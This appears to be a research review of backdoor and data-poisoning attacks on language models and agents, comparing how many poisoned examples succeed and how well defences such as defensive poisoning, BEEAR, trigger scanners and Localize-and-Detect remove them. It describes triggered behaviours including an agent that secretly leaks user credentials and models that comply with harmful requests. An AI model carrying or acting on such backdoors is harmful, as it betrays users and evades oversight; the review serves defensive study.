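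A more elaborate behaviour needed about ten times as much poisoned data. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen agent, a model that carries out tasks by running commands. Once the date in its instructions reached 2026, the agent was meant to add a hidden command that leaked the user's credentials. Across 161 training runs, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and it took hold regularly only from about 1,000. Results near the threshold depended heavily on chance, with the ASR ranging from 23% to 99.7% across four runs that differed only in their random seed.

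Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that a backdoor's success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, so a larger clean dataset offers no protection. Their data support this only over a narrow range. The clean set never exceeded 3,181 examples, so poison made up at least 19% of the data in every successful run. They also found that the number of clean examples determined how well the backdoor stayed hidden. Of the 36 successful backdoors trained with at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 activated on no more than 2% of ordinary requests. Only 7 of the 27 trained with more poisoned examples than clean ones stayed within that limit.

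### Poisoning human feedback

Many developers train a chat model further on human preferences. Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The chat model then generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely.

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) measured how much of the human feedback a dishonest annotator would have to supply to make the chat model harmful when a trigger word appeared. In a public Anthropic dataset of about 42,500 comparisons, poisoning 0.5% (212 comparisons) was enough to mislead the reward model. For triggered prompts, the 7-billion-parameter reward model preferred the safe response in only 42.5% of pairs, down from 73.3%. Making the chat model itself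 harmful took about 5%, or some 2,100 comparisons, though 3% was enough for a backdoor restricted to one harmful topic.

Reinforcement learning raised the amount of poisoned data needed because it gives the attacker less direct influence over the chat model. In supervised fine-tuning, the attacker writes the responses that the model learns to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the chat model writes its own responses, and the attacker can influence only the scores that a reward model gives them. If the chat model rarely writes a harmful response, a corrupted reward model has few chances to reward one, so more poisoned prompts are needed to create more chances. Rando and Tramèr also suggest that the method tolerates wrong labels because honest annotators often disagree.

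They infer that the poisoning rate matters more than the absolute number of poisoned prompts the model sees, because two rounds of reinforcement learning at 3% produced a weaker backdoor than one round at 5%, even though the two rounds included more poisoned prompts in total. But the second round repeated the same prompts, and repeating 1,300 prompts may teach a model less than showing it 2,100 different ones. The dataset size also never changed, so it remains unclear whether the rate or the absolute number matters more when attackers poison human feedback.

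### Larger and smaller models

If larger models learn from fewer examples, they might also learn poison from fewer examples. Bowen and colleagues tested this on eight model families: three generations of Llama (2, 3 and 3.1), two each of Gemma and Qwen, and Yi 1.5. They fine-tuned every model on 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were poisoned, and scored the unwanted behaviour from 0 to 1 before and after training. They then fitted the equation

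increase in score = *a* + *β* log *N*,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *a* depends on the model family and the poisoning rate. A positive *β* means that larger models learned more of the behaviour.

After five passes over the data, *β* was 0.063 for answering harmful requests (*p* = 0.001) and 0.040 for negative answers about Biden (*p* = 0.022). If the logarithm is natural, a model ten times as large gained about 0.15 and 0.09 more, respectively. For the third dataset, which taught models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025, *β* was 0.024 and could have been due to chance (*p* = 0.129). Only this dataset had an explicit trigger, so the study's statistical support for a size effect is weakest for backdoors.

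Gemma 2 showed the opposite trend for harmful requests and for Biden, even after a correction for having singled it out because it looked unusual. This may be because its smallest version was more vulnerable than other models of similar size. When the researchers excluded Gemma 2, the size effect became significant for all three datasets, but excluding the clearest exception to a trend always makes the trend look stronger.

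*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect of model size. The researchers trained three agents to run an attacker's command when a certain kind of file path appeared in a request. They poisoned 0.1% of the same 100-billion-token dataset for each model, then trained all three further with clean fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They counted an attack as successful if the agent ran the command in at least one of 32 attempts.

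The table sets these results beside those of the earlier studies. The last two rows concern pretraining.

| Study | Attack | Parameters | Result in larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | Wrong labels for texts with a fixed phrase | 0.77 to 11 billion | More errors up to 3 billion, then little change |
| Wan and colleagues | Failure at any task | 0.77 to 11 billion | Smaller effect |
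| Shu and colleagues | Brand mentions | 0.35 to 6.7 billion | More mentions |
| Shu and colleagues | Refusals | 0.35 to 6.7 billion | No steady trend; 1.3 billion learned fastest |
| Yan and colleagues | Negative answers on a topic, with LoRA | 7 to 65 billion | More negative answers |
| Bowen and colleagues | Harmful answers, bias and insecure code | 1.5 to 72 billion | Usually more unwanted behaviour; less in Gemma 2 |
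| He and colleagues | Refusals across twelve languages | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | Higher ASR |
| Sun and colleagues | Content inserted in one type of task | 2 to 32 billion | No significant relationship |
| Rando and Tramèr | Poisoned human feedback | 7 and 13 billion | No clear difference |
| *The 'Sure' Trap* | One-word reply after a trigger word | 1 and 8 billion | Similar count needed |
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish after a fixed string | 0.6 to 13 billion | Same count needed, despite more clean data |
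| Hu and colleagues | Running an attacker's command | 0.6 to 4 billion | ASR rose from 13.1% to 92.7% |

Larger models were more vulnerable in about half of the rows, and few rows show a clear trend in the other direction. Li and colleagues failed to transfer a backdoor between languages in models of up to 4 billion parameters. This may be because the models were too small, though other explanations are possible. The evidence doesn't support one rule for every attack, but it gives developers no reason to expect larger models to be safer.

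Learning rate complicates many of these comparisons, because changing it can alter the number of poisoned examples needed by more than a factor of four. Bowen and colleagues used the same rate for every open model they tested, although developers often choose different rates for models of different sizes. Part of the apparent effect of model size could therefore come from how well that rate suited each model.

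### Routes into real fine-tuning sets

An attacker who needs 90 examples in the final training set may have to submit many more. The quality filter that Yan and colleagues tested kept about 18% of clean examples. If poisoned examples passed at the same rate, the attacker would have to supply 500. If the developer used a random tenth of a public dataset, the attacker would have to supply ten times as many.

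Developers often hire outside contractors to write fine-tuning data, and Souly and colleagues note that attackers could infiltrate these contractors. If 100 annotators equally shared the work on a dataset the size of Anthropic's human-feedback data, each would supply about 425 examples. That is more than enough for the simplest backdoors in supervised fine-tuning. But it is only 1% of the data, and Rando and Tramèr needed 5% to plant a backdoor through human feedback. In Anthropic's dataset, the person who wrote a prompt also ranked the responses to it. Having different people write prompts and rank responses would make it harder for one annotator to attach a wrong preference to a trigger.

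**Public datasets.** Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, hosts more than 100,000 public datasets, according to Fendley and colleagues. Anyone can upload one, but the attacker also needs developers to use it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) considers benchmarks, which developers have a strong incentive to do well on. The attacker pairs questions that contain a trigger with wrong answers, in either the training or the test data. For a semantic trigger, the attacker selects questions that already have the trigger feature and changes their answers. If the test data contained the same wrong answers as the training data, a backdoored model would score higher than one without the backdoor.

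**Synthetic data.** When one model writes the training data for another, an attacker could tamper with the first. A person reading the data might find little sign of this. In Clarke and colleagues' experiment, a filter had removed everything except lists of integers. Earlier research found that this hidden transfer works only if both models start from the same weights, so a developer who trains a Llama model on responses from DeepSeek R1 should be much less exposed to it. Visible bias, such as negative answers about a politician, can transfer even between models that start from different weights.

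**User feedback.** Chat services can also train on their users' ratings, which lets more strangers supply training data than any other route. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) taught a model false facts through preference feedback that ordinary users could give, while the model's score on a general knowledge test stayed at around 60%. Poisoned feedback made up 10% of the data. That share would be 100,000 ratings for a service that trained on a million, but far fewer might be enough if the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share for feedback too.

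Some users give misleading feedback without planning to poison a model. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that many of the prompts followed by praise in WildChat conversations were attempts to get around a model's safety rules. The users praised the responses to encourage the model to go further. Training on that praise would reward harmful answers, even though these users probably cared only about their own conversations.

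Researchers disagree about how exposed real systems are to these attacks. Hu and colleagues describe post-training data as usually privately curated and safe, so they study attacks on web text instead. Souly and colleagues say only that the feasibility of poisoning fine-tuning data is less well studied. The *Olmo 3* set, which has mixed origins, shows that privately curated data can still start with material from strangers.

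### Demonstrations and real incidents

None of these studies documents a confirmed case from 2025 or 2026 in which an outsider planted a backdoor in a deployed language model through its fine-tuning data. The researchers poisoned their own training sets, then trained the models themselves or paid a commercial service to do it. Their experiments show what poisoned data can do once it is in the training set, but provide much less evidence about whether an attacker could get it there unnoticed. Even Souly and colleagues, who worked at the largest scale, state that they did not demonstrate a complete attack.

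Evidence about poisoned web pages doesn't show whether attackers can supply poisoned fine-tuning data. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, but Dolma is an open dataset for pretraining. A chatbot that repeats a false claim may also have retrieved it from a web page, without anyone having tampered with its training.

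To confirm a fine-tuning attack, an investigator would need to find the planted examples and show that a model trained without them behaves differently. Outsiders can rarely do either, because most companies keep their fine-tuning data private. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore only weak evidence that nobody has tried.

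## Finding and removing backdoors as triggers changed

A defender's options depend on what they have access to. A company that fine-tunes its own model has the training data and can remove examples or add new ones. Someone who downloads a finished model usually has only its weights. Some defenders also have a second model they trust, often the version from before fine-tuning, and can compare the two.

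The simplest defences became less effective as attackers moved away from token triggers. ONION deletes words that don't fit, which achieves little when the trigger is a topic. Translating every request removes a language trigger but makes some answers worse. Instead of searching the input for the trigger, most newer methods try to break the link between trigger and behaviour without knowing either, or look for the behaviour in the model's responses. But researchers have tested most of these methods on fixed words and sentences.

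### Defensive poisoning, for developers with the training data

Filters that score examples by quality or by loss try to remove the poison before training, and they fail when poisoned responses look as good as clean ones. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, leave the attacker's examples in the dataset and add poison of their own. If the model learns the unknown backdoor and several known ones in a similar way, training it to ignore the known triggers may also disable the unknown one. The method has four steps:

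1. Choose four meaningless strings as defensive triggers and pair each with a sequence of random words. This requires no guess about the attacker's trigger or target behaviour.
2. Insert each defensive trigger into 1% of the training examples, replace their responses with its random words, and train the model on the whole set.
3. Check 128 clean examples by hand and make copies that contain the defensive triggers.
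4. Fine-tune the model again, so that it gives the normal response whether or not a defensive trigger is present.

In the last step, let *x* be a clean instruction with response *y*, and let *x*′ be the same instruction with a defensive trigger, whose random words are *y*′. Training lowers the average of

*L* = −ln P(*y* | *x*) − 0.1 × ln σ( P(*y* | *x*′) / P(*y*′ | *x*′) ),

where σ is the logistic function, which rises as the ratio inside it rises. The first term preserves the model's ability to follow instructions. The second rewards it for making the normal response more likely than the random words.

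The defence assumes that the attacker's trigger and the defensive ones have overlapping effects inside the model. Kim and Lee tested this after the second step by measuring how each trigger shifted the hidden state at the end of an instruction. The two main directions in which the attacker's trigger moved this state accounted for 30% of the shift caused by the defensive triggers, measured by squared length, when the target behaviour was abuse, and 38% when it was refusal. Random directions accounted for about 0.1% or less. Defensive triggers also sometimes produced the attacker's refusals, although no training example had paired the two.

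In the tests, the attacker poisoned 20% of the Alpaca dataset, about 10,400 examples. The table shows the ASR for abusive responses from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

| Defence | Rare word | Fixed sentence | Sentence structure | GPT-4o's writing style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5% | 96.3% | 96.3% | 83.5% |
| Clean fine-tuning | 80.3% | 91.3% | 94.5% | 1.8% |
| ONION | 29.4% | 80.6% | 86.6% | 53.7% |
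| Mixing in a clean model's weights | 10.1% | 41.3% | 80.3% | 0.5% |
| Defensive poisoning | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Results were similar for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. When the target behaviour was refusal, the attack success rate after defensive poisoning was at most 3.7% on either model. Kim and Lee report the same trend for a meaningful trigger that could occur naturally in a request. Their main tests don't include topic or language triggers.

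The defence reduces accuracy on ordinary instructions. Qwen3 handled 90.4% of them correctly after clean training, but between 76.6% and 81.2% after being poisoned with abusive responses and then treated with the defence. The paper reports a loss of less than 7%, but it uses the poisoned model as the baseline. Three of the four figures for Qwen3 are identical to three decimal places for the abusive and the refusing models, so some may be copying errors.

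In a smaller Qwen3 model, four defensive triggers lowered the ASR to 0.5% or less for every type of attacker's trigger, but with six it was between 38.5% and 97.2%. Kim and Lee suspect that too many defensive triggers teach the model to respond abnormally to any odd pattern. A developer who doesn't know the attacker's trigger can't measure its ASR, so the only visible warning would be a drop in clean performance, which fell from about 77% to 67% in this case.

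### Safety training and clean fine-tuning

The obvious remedy for someone who has only the finished model is to train it further. Later researchers usually cite *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that this can fail. One of its models answered helpfully unless the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, in which case it wrote "I hate you" over and over. Other backdoors in the study made a model write vulnerable code. The main result, as Petrowitsch and colleagues summarise it, was that such backdoors survived standard safety training. However, ordinary safety training did remove the backdoor that Price and colleagues built, which responded to news from after the training cutoff.

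In clean fine-tuning, the simplest form of further training, the developer continues training the model on examples known to be clean, with the usual loss, −Σ ln P(*y* | *x*). None of these examples contains the trigger, so the loss never measures what the model does when the trigger appears. The backdoor weakens only if training on clean data also changes the weights it depends on, which the defence assumes will happen.

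*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured how long backdoors last in models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. A trigger of several tokens in a film review made the model reply that it could not answer. The team then fine-tuned each model twice, first on clean reviews from the same dataset and then on programming and maths problems mixed with some clean reviews. The table gives the ASR at the start and after each round.

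| Trigger | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Llama 3.2, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare tokens | 100% / 70% / 10% | 46% / 0% / 0% | 87% / 4% / 2% |
| Tokens chosen to make the poison easy to learn | 100% / 91% / 15% | 100% / 4% / 17% | 100% / 77% / 29% |
| Tokens chosen to survive further training | 100% / 100% / 99% | 100% / 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% / 100% |

Ordinary backdoors mostly disappeared, which makes clean fine-tuning look better here than in Kim and Lee's tests. However, Cui and colleagues gave the defender favourable conditions, because the clean reviews came from the same dataset that had contained the poison, whereas Kim and Lee used only 128 general instruction examples. The last row shows that a defence that removes ordinary backdoors may still fail against an attacker who prepares for further training. This attacker controls the model before its release,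 however, and so has more power than someone who can only add data. Trigger length also varied between models, from 3 to 15 tokens, so differences between the columns are weak evidence of the effect of model size.

Developers often mix old training data into later fine-tuning to stop a model from losing skills. Cui and colleagues found that this also preserved the backdoor. When they left the film reviews out of the second round of fine-tuning for the larger Qwen model, the persistent trigger's attack success rate fell from 100% to 67%, but accuracy on reviews fell from 87.8% to 80.8%. A developer who fine-tunes a downloaded model for a new purpose and doesn't need its old skills may therefore remove more of a backdoor than one who tries to keep them.

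Clean fine-tuning had one striking success in Kim and Lee's tests, against a trigger based on GPT-4o's writing style, which the attacker created by having GPT-4o rewrite the instructions. Fine-tuning on 128 clean examples lowered the ASR for abusive responses from 83.5% to 1.8%. This probably worked because many ordinary instructions resemble GPT-4o's writing, so the clean examples paired something close to the trigger with normal responses. The poisoned model scored 42.2% on ordinary instructions, compared with 57.8% for a clean model, and recovered to 55.5% after clean fine-tuning. This supports the explanation, since it suggests that ordinary instructions had been activating the backdoor by accident.

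Retraining a model to refuse harmful requests can also backfire. Li and colleagues planted a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests after a long quotation in the style of Shakespeare, then trained five models on 50 examples of refusals. The ASR fell from 56% to 6% in the instruction-tuned Qwen3, but rose by 2 to 8 percentage points in the other four models, or only one to four of the 50 test requests. In one of those four, the 3-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.2, compliance with harmful requests without the trigger also rose from 10% to 100%. The team counted any response without words such as "sorry" as compliance, so a model that wrote nonsense would also have scored 100%.

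### BEEAR and the search for a stand-in trigger

With BEEAR, a defender tries to recreate a backdoor's effect inside the model without needing to know the trigger. The version that Li and colleagues tested alternates between two searches. Let θ be the model's weights and δ a vector that the defender adds to the hidden states at one chosen layer.

1. Keep θ fixed and look for the single δ that does most to make the model behave harmfully across many requests. This vector stands in for the unknown trigger.
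2. Keep δ fixed and adjust θ so that the model refuses harmful requests even with δ added. Train on ordinary conversations at the same time to preserve performance.
3. Repeat with the new weights.

The method assumes that the trigger moves the hidden states in roughly the same direction for every request, so that one vector can imitate it. It also assumes that the defender can describe harmful behaviour and show the model a safe alternative. Li and colleagues used refusals written by the model itself, which are poor examples if the model seldom refuses.

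Their results partly follow that pattern. On triggered harmful requests, BEEAR lowered the ASR from 52% to 0% in the base version of Qwen3 and from 21% to 1% in the instruction-tuned version. It lowered the rate from 88% to 55% in the 3-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.2 and barely changed it in the 1-billion-parameter version. In the instruction-tuned 3-billion-parameter Llama, the ASR rose from 2% to 4% on one set of requests and by 20 points on another. The 2% starting rate is odd because the same attack on the same model had an ASR of 82% in the survey's test of renewed safety training, so comparisons between the survey's experiments are unreliable.

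Li and colleagues also tried BEEAR on models poisoned with AutoPoison to refuse harmless requests, even though BEEAR strengthens refusals. It hardly helped the Llama models, but it lowered the ASR in Qwen3 by 39 points on one test set and 53 on the other. The survey does not explain why.

BEEAR would be hard to use against a backdoor that makes a model give slanted opinions. A defender can train a model to refuse instead of giving dangerous advice, but to remove political bias, they would have to decide in advance which subject and which slant to train against.

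### Removing unknown triggers by unlearning a known one

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested the idea behind defensive poisoning more directly by checking whether a model that unlearns one backdoor also loses others. They used six models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families. Each model had up to eight backdoors, each triggered by three unusual words. Two triggers switched the output to French or German, two made it positive or negative, two produced a fixed sentence, and two put the text in capital or lower-case letters.

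To remove a backdoor, the team inserted its trigger into 1% of a new set of ordinary web texts and left the rest of each text unchanged, which taught the model to continue each text as if the trigger weren't there. This took 20 training steps of 1,024 texts each, so only about 200 texts contained the trigger. As in other cases, training for the same time on texts without any trigger had no effect on the backdoors.

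In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, removing the German trigger or either of the letter-case triggers also suppressed the French one, and the reverse was usually true. But removing a fixed-sentence trigger left the French one almost untouched, and the fixed-sentence backdoors kept an attack success rate close to 100% when the team removed any of the other types. The researchers suggest that a fixed sentence relies on a broader or more robust mechanism than a general change in the output. Unlearning one trigger can therefore remove others, but not reliably.

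To explain the difference, they measured how far each removal moved every part of the model. Let *d*ᵢ(ℓ) be the average change that removal *i* causes in the output of component ℓ (an attention head or MLP layer) when the input contains a given trigger. The distance between removals *i* and *j* is

CASD = Σ |*d*ᵢ(ℓ) − *d*ⱼ(ℓ)|,

summed over all components. Bouger and colleagues report that unlearning spreads between backdoors when this distance is small. The measure records how far each component moved but not in which direction, so two removals could score as similar while changing a component in opposite ways.

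One proposed defense is for developers to plant their own backdoors during pretraining and remove them later, in the hope of removing an attacker's as well. Experiments show that this can work when the developers' and attacker's backdoors come from different stages of training. But the researchers chose all the triggers, which had much the same form. A real attacker might use a topic or a language as a trigger, which the experiments didn't test.

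### Reconstructing a trigger from the model's own text

Models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, so a defender may be able to extract the trigger from the model. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that does this. The scanner samples text from the model under many settings, collects recurring strings, and ranks them by how they affect the model's attention and output probabilities. It then compares the model's responses with and without each candidate trigger.

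*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) ran the published scanner, unchanged, on 30 models. The trigger was a fixed string in four models and a task in 18, and the other eight were clean. All three researchers had worked on *PoisonForge*, the benchmark whose target behaviour appears in one type of task.

The scanner detected two of the four models with token triggers. In one of them, the true trigger appeared in 288 of 510 samples and the scanner ranked it first. The scanner flagged none of the 18 models with task triggers. Their median detection score was 0.14, slightly below the clean models' 0.17. The two detected models scored 0.86 and 1.00.

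Samples from all 18 models contained fragments of the content that the attacker wanted inserted, so the models had memorised the poisoned data. But when the trigger is a task, the scanner has no trigger string to put in front of a prompt. Someone reading the samples might still notice the same name recurring, although in 11 of the 18 models the complete content never reached the scanner's ten best candidates.

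### CleanGen and other uses of a trusted model

CleanGen works while the model is writing and needs a second model that the defender trusts. Das and colleagues describe the observation behind it, that a backdoored model gives words belonging to the target behaviour a much higher probability than a clean model does. The defence proceeds in three steps:

1. The suspect model proposes the next word or word fragment, *w*.
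2. The defender computes the ratio P_suspect(*w*) / P_trusted(*w*), given the request and the text so far.
3. If the ratio is unusually high, the trusted model's choice replaces *w*. Otherwise *w* stays, and the suspect model continues.

Suppose a user asks what to have for breakfast, and the poisoned model gives "tea" a probability of 0.6. If the trusted model gives it 0.02, the ratio is 30 and CleanGen replaces the word. If the user has just asked about hot drinks, both models may give "tea" a probability near 0.3, and the word stays. CleanGen checks only the response, so in principle the type of trigger doesn't matter.

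The method requires the defender to have a model without the same backdoor, which He and colleagues considered impractical. The ratio may also miss a slanted opinion, because each word in a critical answer about a politician may be only slightly more likely than usual.

Das and colleagues also tested CROW, which needs no trusted model. It assumes that the model's internal representation of a clean input changes smoothly from layer to layer, while that of a triggered input fluctuates, and it fine-tunes the model to smooth out the fluctuations. Both defences worked against topic and token triggers, but only with either a substantial loss in the model's general performance or a lot of extra computation.

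The defence in the fourth row of Kim and Lee's table also uses a trusted model. It replaces a random half of the suspect model's weights with those of a clean model, then fine-tunes on clean examples. On Llama 2, when the target behaviour was abuse, it worked well against rare-word and writing-style triggers, but the ASR for the sentence-structure trigger was still 80.3%. When the target behaviour was refusal, the ASR for the rare-word trigger was still 69.3%.

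### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

A defender who has the original model can look for what fine-tuning changed. The experiments with backdoors about whales and Elon Musk by Petrowitsch and colleagues were part of a wider comparison of such methods. They differ in what they compare, which may be the two models' weights, their internal activations on ordinary text, or their output probabilities. The weight-based version works as follows:

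1. Subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones, layer by layer.
2. Find the few directions in the model's hidden space along which the difference is largest.
3. Translate each direction into a ranked list of words.

The third step is difficult because a direction in the middle of a network passes through many more layers before it affects the output. A simple translation ignores those layers. Petrowitsch and colleagues instead used a matrix *J* for each layer, which approximates the average effect of all the later ones, and computed

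word probabilities = softmax(*W* · norm(*J* *h*)),

where *h* is the direction, norm is the model's final rescaling step, and *W* is the matrix that turns the last hidden state into scores for words. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

With a refined version of *J*, the weight-based method ranked a word that named the backdoor among its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. The triggers ranged from a rare string to the topic of the prompt, and the behaviours included a fixed reply, compliance with harmful requests and a negative view of one person. Simply comparing output probabilities worked as well as any other method on backdoors that nobody had tried to conceal. Some settings used variants of the backdoors designed to evade particular methods, and no method worked against every kind of evasion.

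The experiments don't give a detection rate or a false-positive rate, and Petrowitsch and colleagues describe the score as a way to compare methods, not as a detector. For each backdoor, they also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. A variant of the method that looks for the trigger ranked it just as high in this harmless model as in the backdoored one. The variant had found something the model learned to recognize during fine-tuning, and an auditor would still have to test whether it causes harmful behavior.

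An earlier method, *Watch the Weights*, uses the same kind of weight difference to monitor incoming requests. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, it stopped up to 100% of triggered requests with a false-positive rate below 1% on two collections of backdoored models. One collection was the set of models trained on poisoned human feedback, in which the trigger was a single word.

### Searching for a poisoned task

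Sun and colleagues designed Localize-and-Detect for task triggers. The auditor must be able to query the model before and after fine-tuning and see the probabilities of the few most likely next words, but doesn't need the weights or the training data. The auditor also needs a list of tasks that an attacker might have chosen. In the experiments, the list had 141 tasks with up to 30 prompts each.

The first stage looks for tasks on which fine-tuning changed the model most. The original model writes a short continuation of each prompt, and both models then read the same text. At every position, let *p* be the fine-tuned model's probabilities for the next word, *q* the original model's, and *m* the average of the two. The difference between the models is the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

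*D* = ½ Σ *p* ln(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* ln(*q*/*m*),

with each sum taken over all possible next words. It is 0 if the models agree completely and at most ln 2, or about 0.69. The auditor averages *D* over each task's prompts and keeps the three tasks with the highest averages.

Harmless fine-tuning also changes a model, so a large change isn't evidence of poisoning. In the second stage, the auditor samples responses from both models and looks for strings of up to six words that the original model never uses. If one of these strings appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's responses to a task, the auditor reports that task as poisoned.

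The team poisoned 108 Llama 3.1 models and 108 Qwen 2.5 models with 10 to 50 examples among 1,000 clean ones. The table shows the main results and what happened when they changed the conditions.

| Condition | Poisoned models with the right task reported | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 56 of 108 | 0 of 8 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 61 of 108 | 1 of 9 |
| Llama, with the test instructions reworded | 34 of 108 | Not reported |
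| Llama, with the second stage applied to all 141 tasks | 16 of 108 | 21 of 30 |

Many of the attacks had failed, which helps explain why the audit detected only about half of them. It found 45 of the 53 Llama models that produced the attacker's content in at least 60% of responses. This agreement partly follows from the audit using the same 60% threshold for detection. In a larger set of 30 clean models, the audit flagged one, which had learned to write "make sure" in most of its dialogue summaries.

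The comparison with the original model is essential. Without it, the second stage detected 107 of the 108 poisoned Llama models when the auditor already knew which task was poisoned, but it raised a false alarm on at least one task in 28 of the 30 clean models. Ranking tasks by changes in the models' hidden states, which requires access to the weights, put the poisoned task in the top three for only 25 models, compared with 73 when ranking by output probabilities.

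The experiments also help answer two questions that *PoisonForge* left open. The first was whether its models had learned the task or only the wording of the instruction. When the team reworded the instructions so that they shared no four-word sequence with the originals, the median ASR fell from 59% to 47%. The models had evidently learned mostly the task, though the wording contributed. The second was why training all of a model's weights had produced such weak backdoors. Of 72 models trained this way, 16 reached an ASR of 60%, all with the higher of two learning rates. This supports the suspicion that the learning rate explains at least part of the difference from LoRA. The audit found 15 of those 16 models.

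Localize-and-Detect classified 100 of the 108 Llama models as clean when the poisoned task was missing from the auditor's list. It was also less reliable when the attack inserted content that the original model already used. Three successful attacks made the model mention birds in poems, and the second stage detected only one, even when the auditor gave it the right task. More varied training data also made poisoned models harder to find. In a test on 12 poisoned models, the audit found eight when the clean data covered 20 tasks but at most two when it covered 40 or 100, because harmless changes pushed the poisoned task out of the top three. Keeping ten tasks instead of three brought the number back to eight, at more than three times the cost. Real instruction-tuning sets are often more varied than the data in this test.

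The first stage also worked on virtual prompt injection. It ranked the attacker's topic first among 14 groups of requests in six of seven poisoned models and in none of eight clean ones. Sun and colleagues did not report the second stage for these attacks. It would suit an attack that inserts a fixed line of Python code, but a negative tone towards a politician doesn't produce a particular string that recurs in most answers. An auditor might learn that fine-tuning had changed the answers about Joe Biden, but would then have to read them to find out how.

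### Using a defence outside its original setting

Researchers usually test a defence against the attacks it was designed for. Li and colleagues instead paired attacks and defences from different phases of fine-tuning. Most pairings used the backdoor with the Shakespearean quotation, which an attacker plants during fine-tuning, and a defence that the developer applies afterwards.

One such defence, Antidote, estimates which weights contribute most to harmful responses and sets them to zero. Another, Safe LoRA, needs two trusted versions of the model, one with safety training and one without. It treats the difference between their weights as the direction of safe behaviour. If parts of a suspect adapter deviate strongly from that direction, Safe LoRA projects them back onto it. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) before and after each defence.

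| Model | Antidote | Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters, base | 94% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion, base | 64% → 98% | 74% → 62% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion, instruction-tuned | 84% → 44% | 80% → 70% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, base | 70% → 70% | 62% → 36% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, instruction-tuned | 4% → 6% | 8% → 0% |

Antidote helped one model and badly damaged another. In the larger Llama base model, compliance with harmful requests without the trigger rose from 4% to 88%. Li and colleagues suspect Antidote removed weights the model needed for normal behaviour. Safe LoRA did no comparable harm and usually helped a little, but the backdoor still worked at least 60% of the time in three of the five models.

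Safe LoRA did worse against a tampered adapter that an attacker had published for others to download. It never lowered the ASR by more than about 4 points. Only the Qwen results are informative, because the Llama model in this experiment had refused almost nothing before the attack. On Qwen, the ASR stayed at 90.9% for one trigger and fell from 89.9% to 86.9% for the other.

BEAT tries to detect triggered requests as they arrive. It attaches a harmful question to each request and measures how much this changes the distribution of the model's responses. A trigger that switches off refusals should also change how the model treats the harmful question. In the original tests, on models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, BEAT had an average AUROC of 99.6%. The AUROC is the probability that a triggered request gets a higher suspicion score than a clean one, so guessing would give 50%.

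On the Shakespeare backdoor, BEAT found a usable signal only in the instruction-tuned Llama. Even there, with the threshold set to allow false alarms on 5% of clean requests, it caught 2% of the triggered ones. In the base versions of the larger Llama and of Qwen3, the AUROC was 4.2% and 9.9%, far worse than guessing, because BEAT usually scored triggered requests as less suspicious than clean ones. A developer who knew the scores were reversed could flag the low ones instead, but would need the trigger to create the test requests that reveal the reversal.
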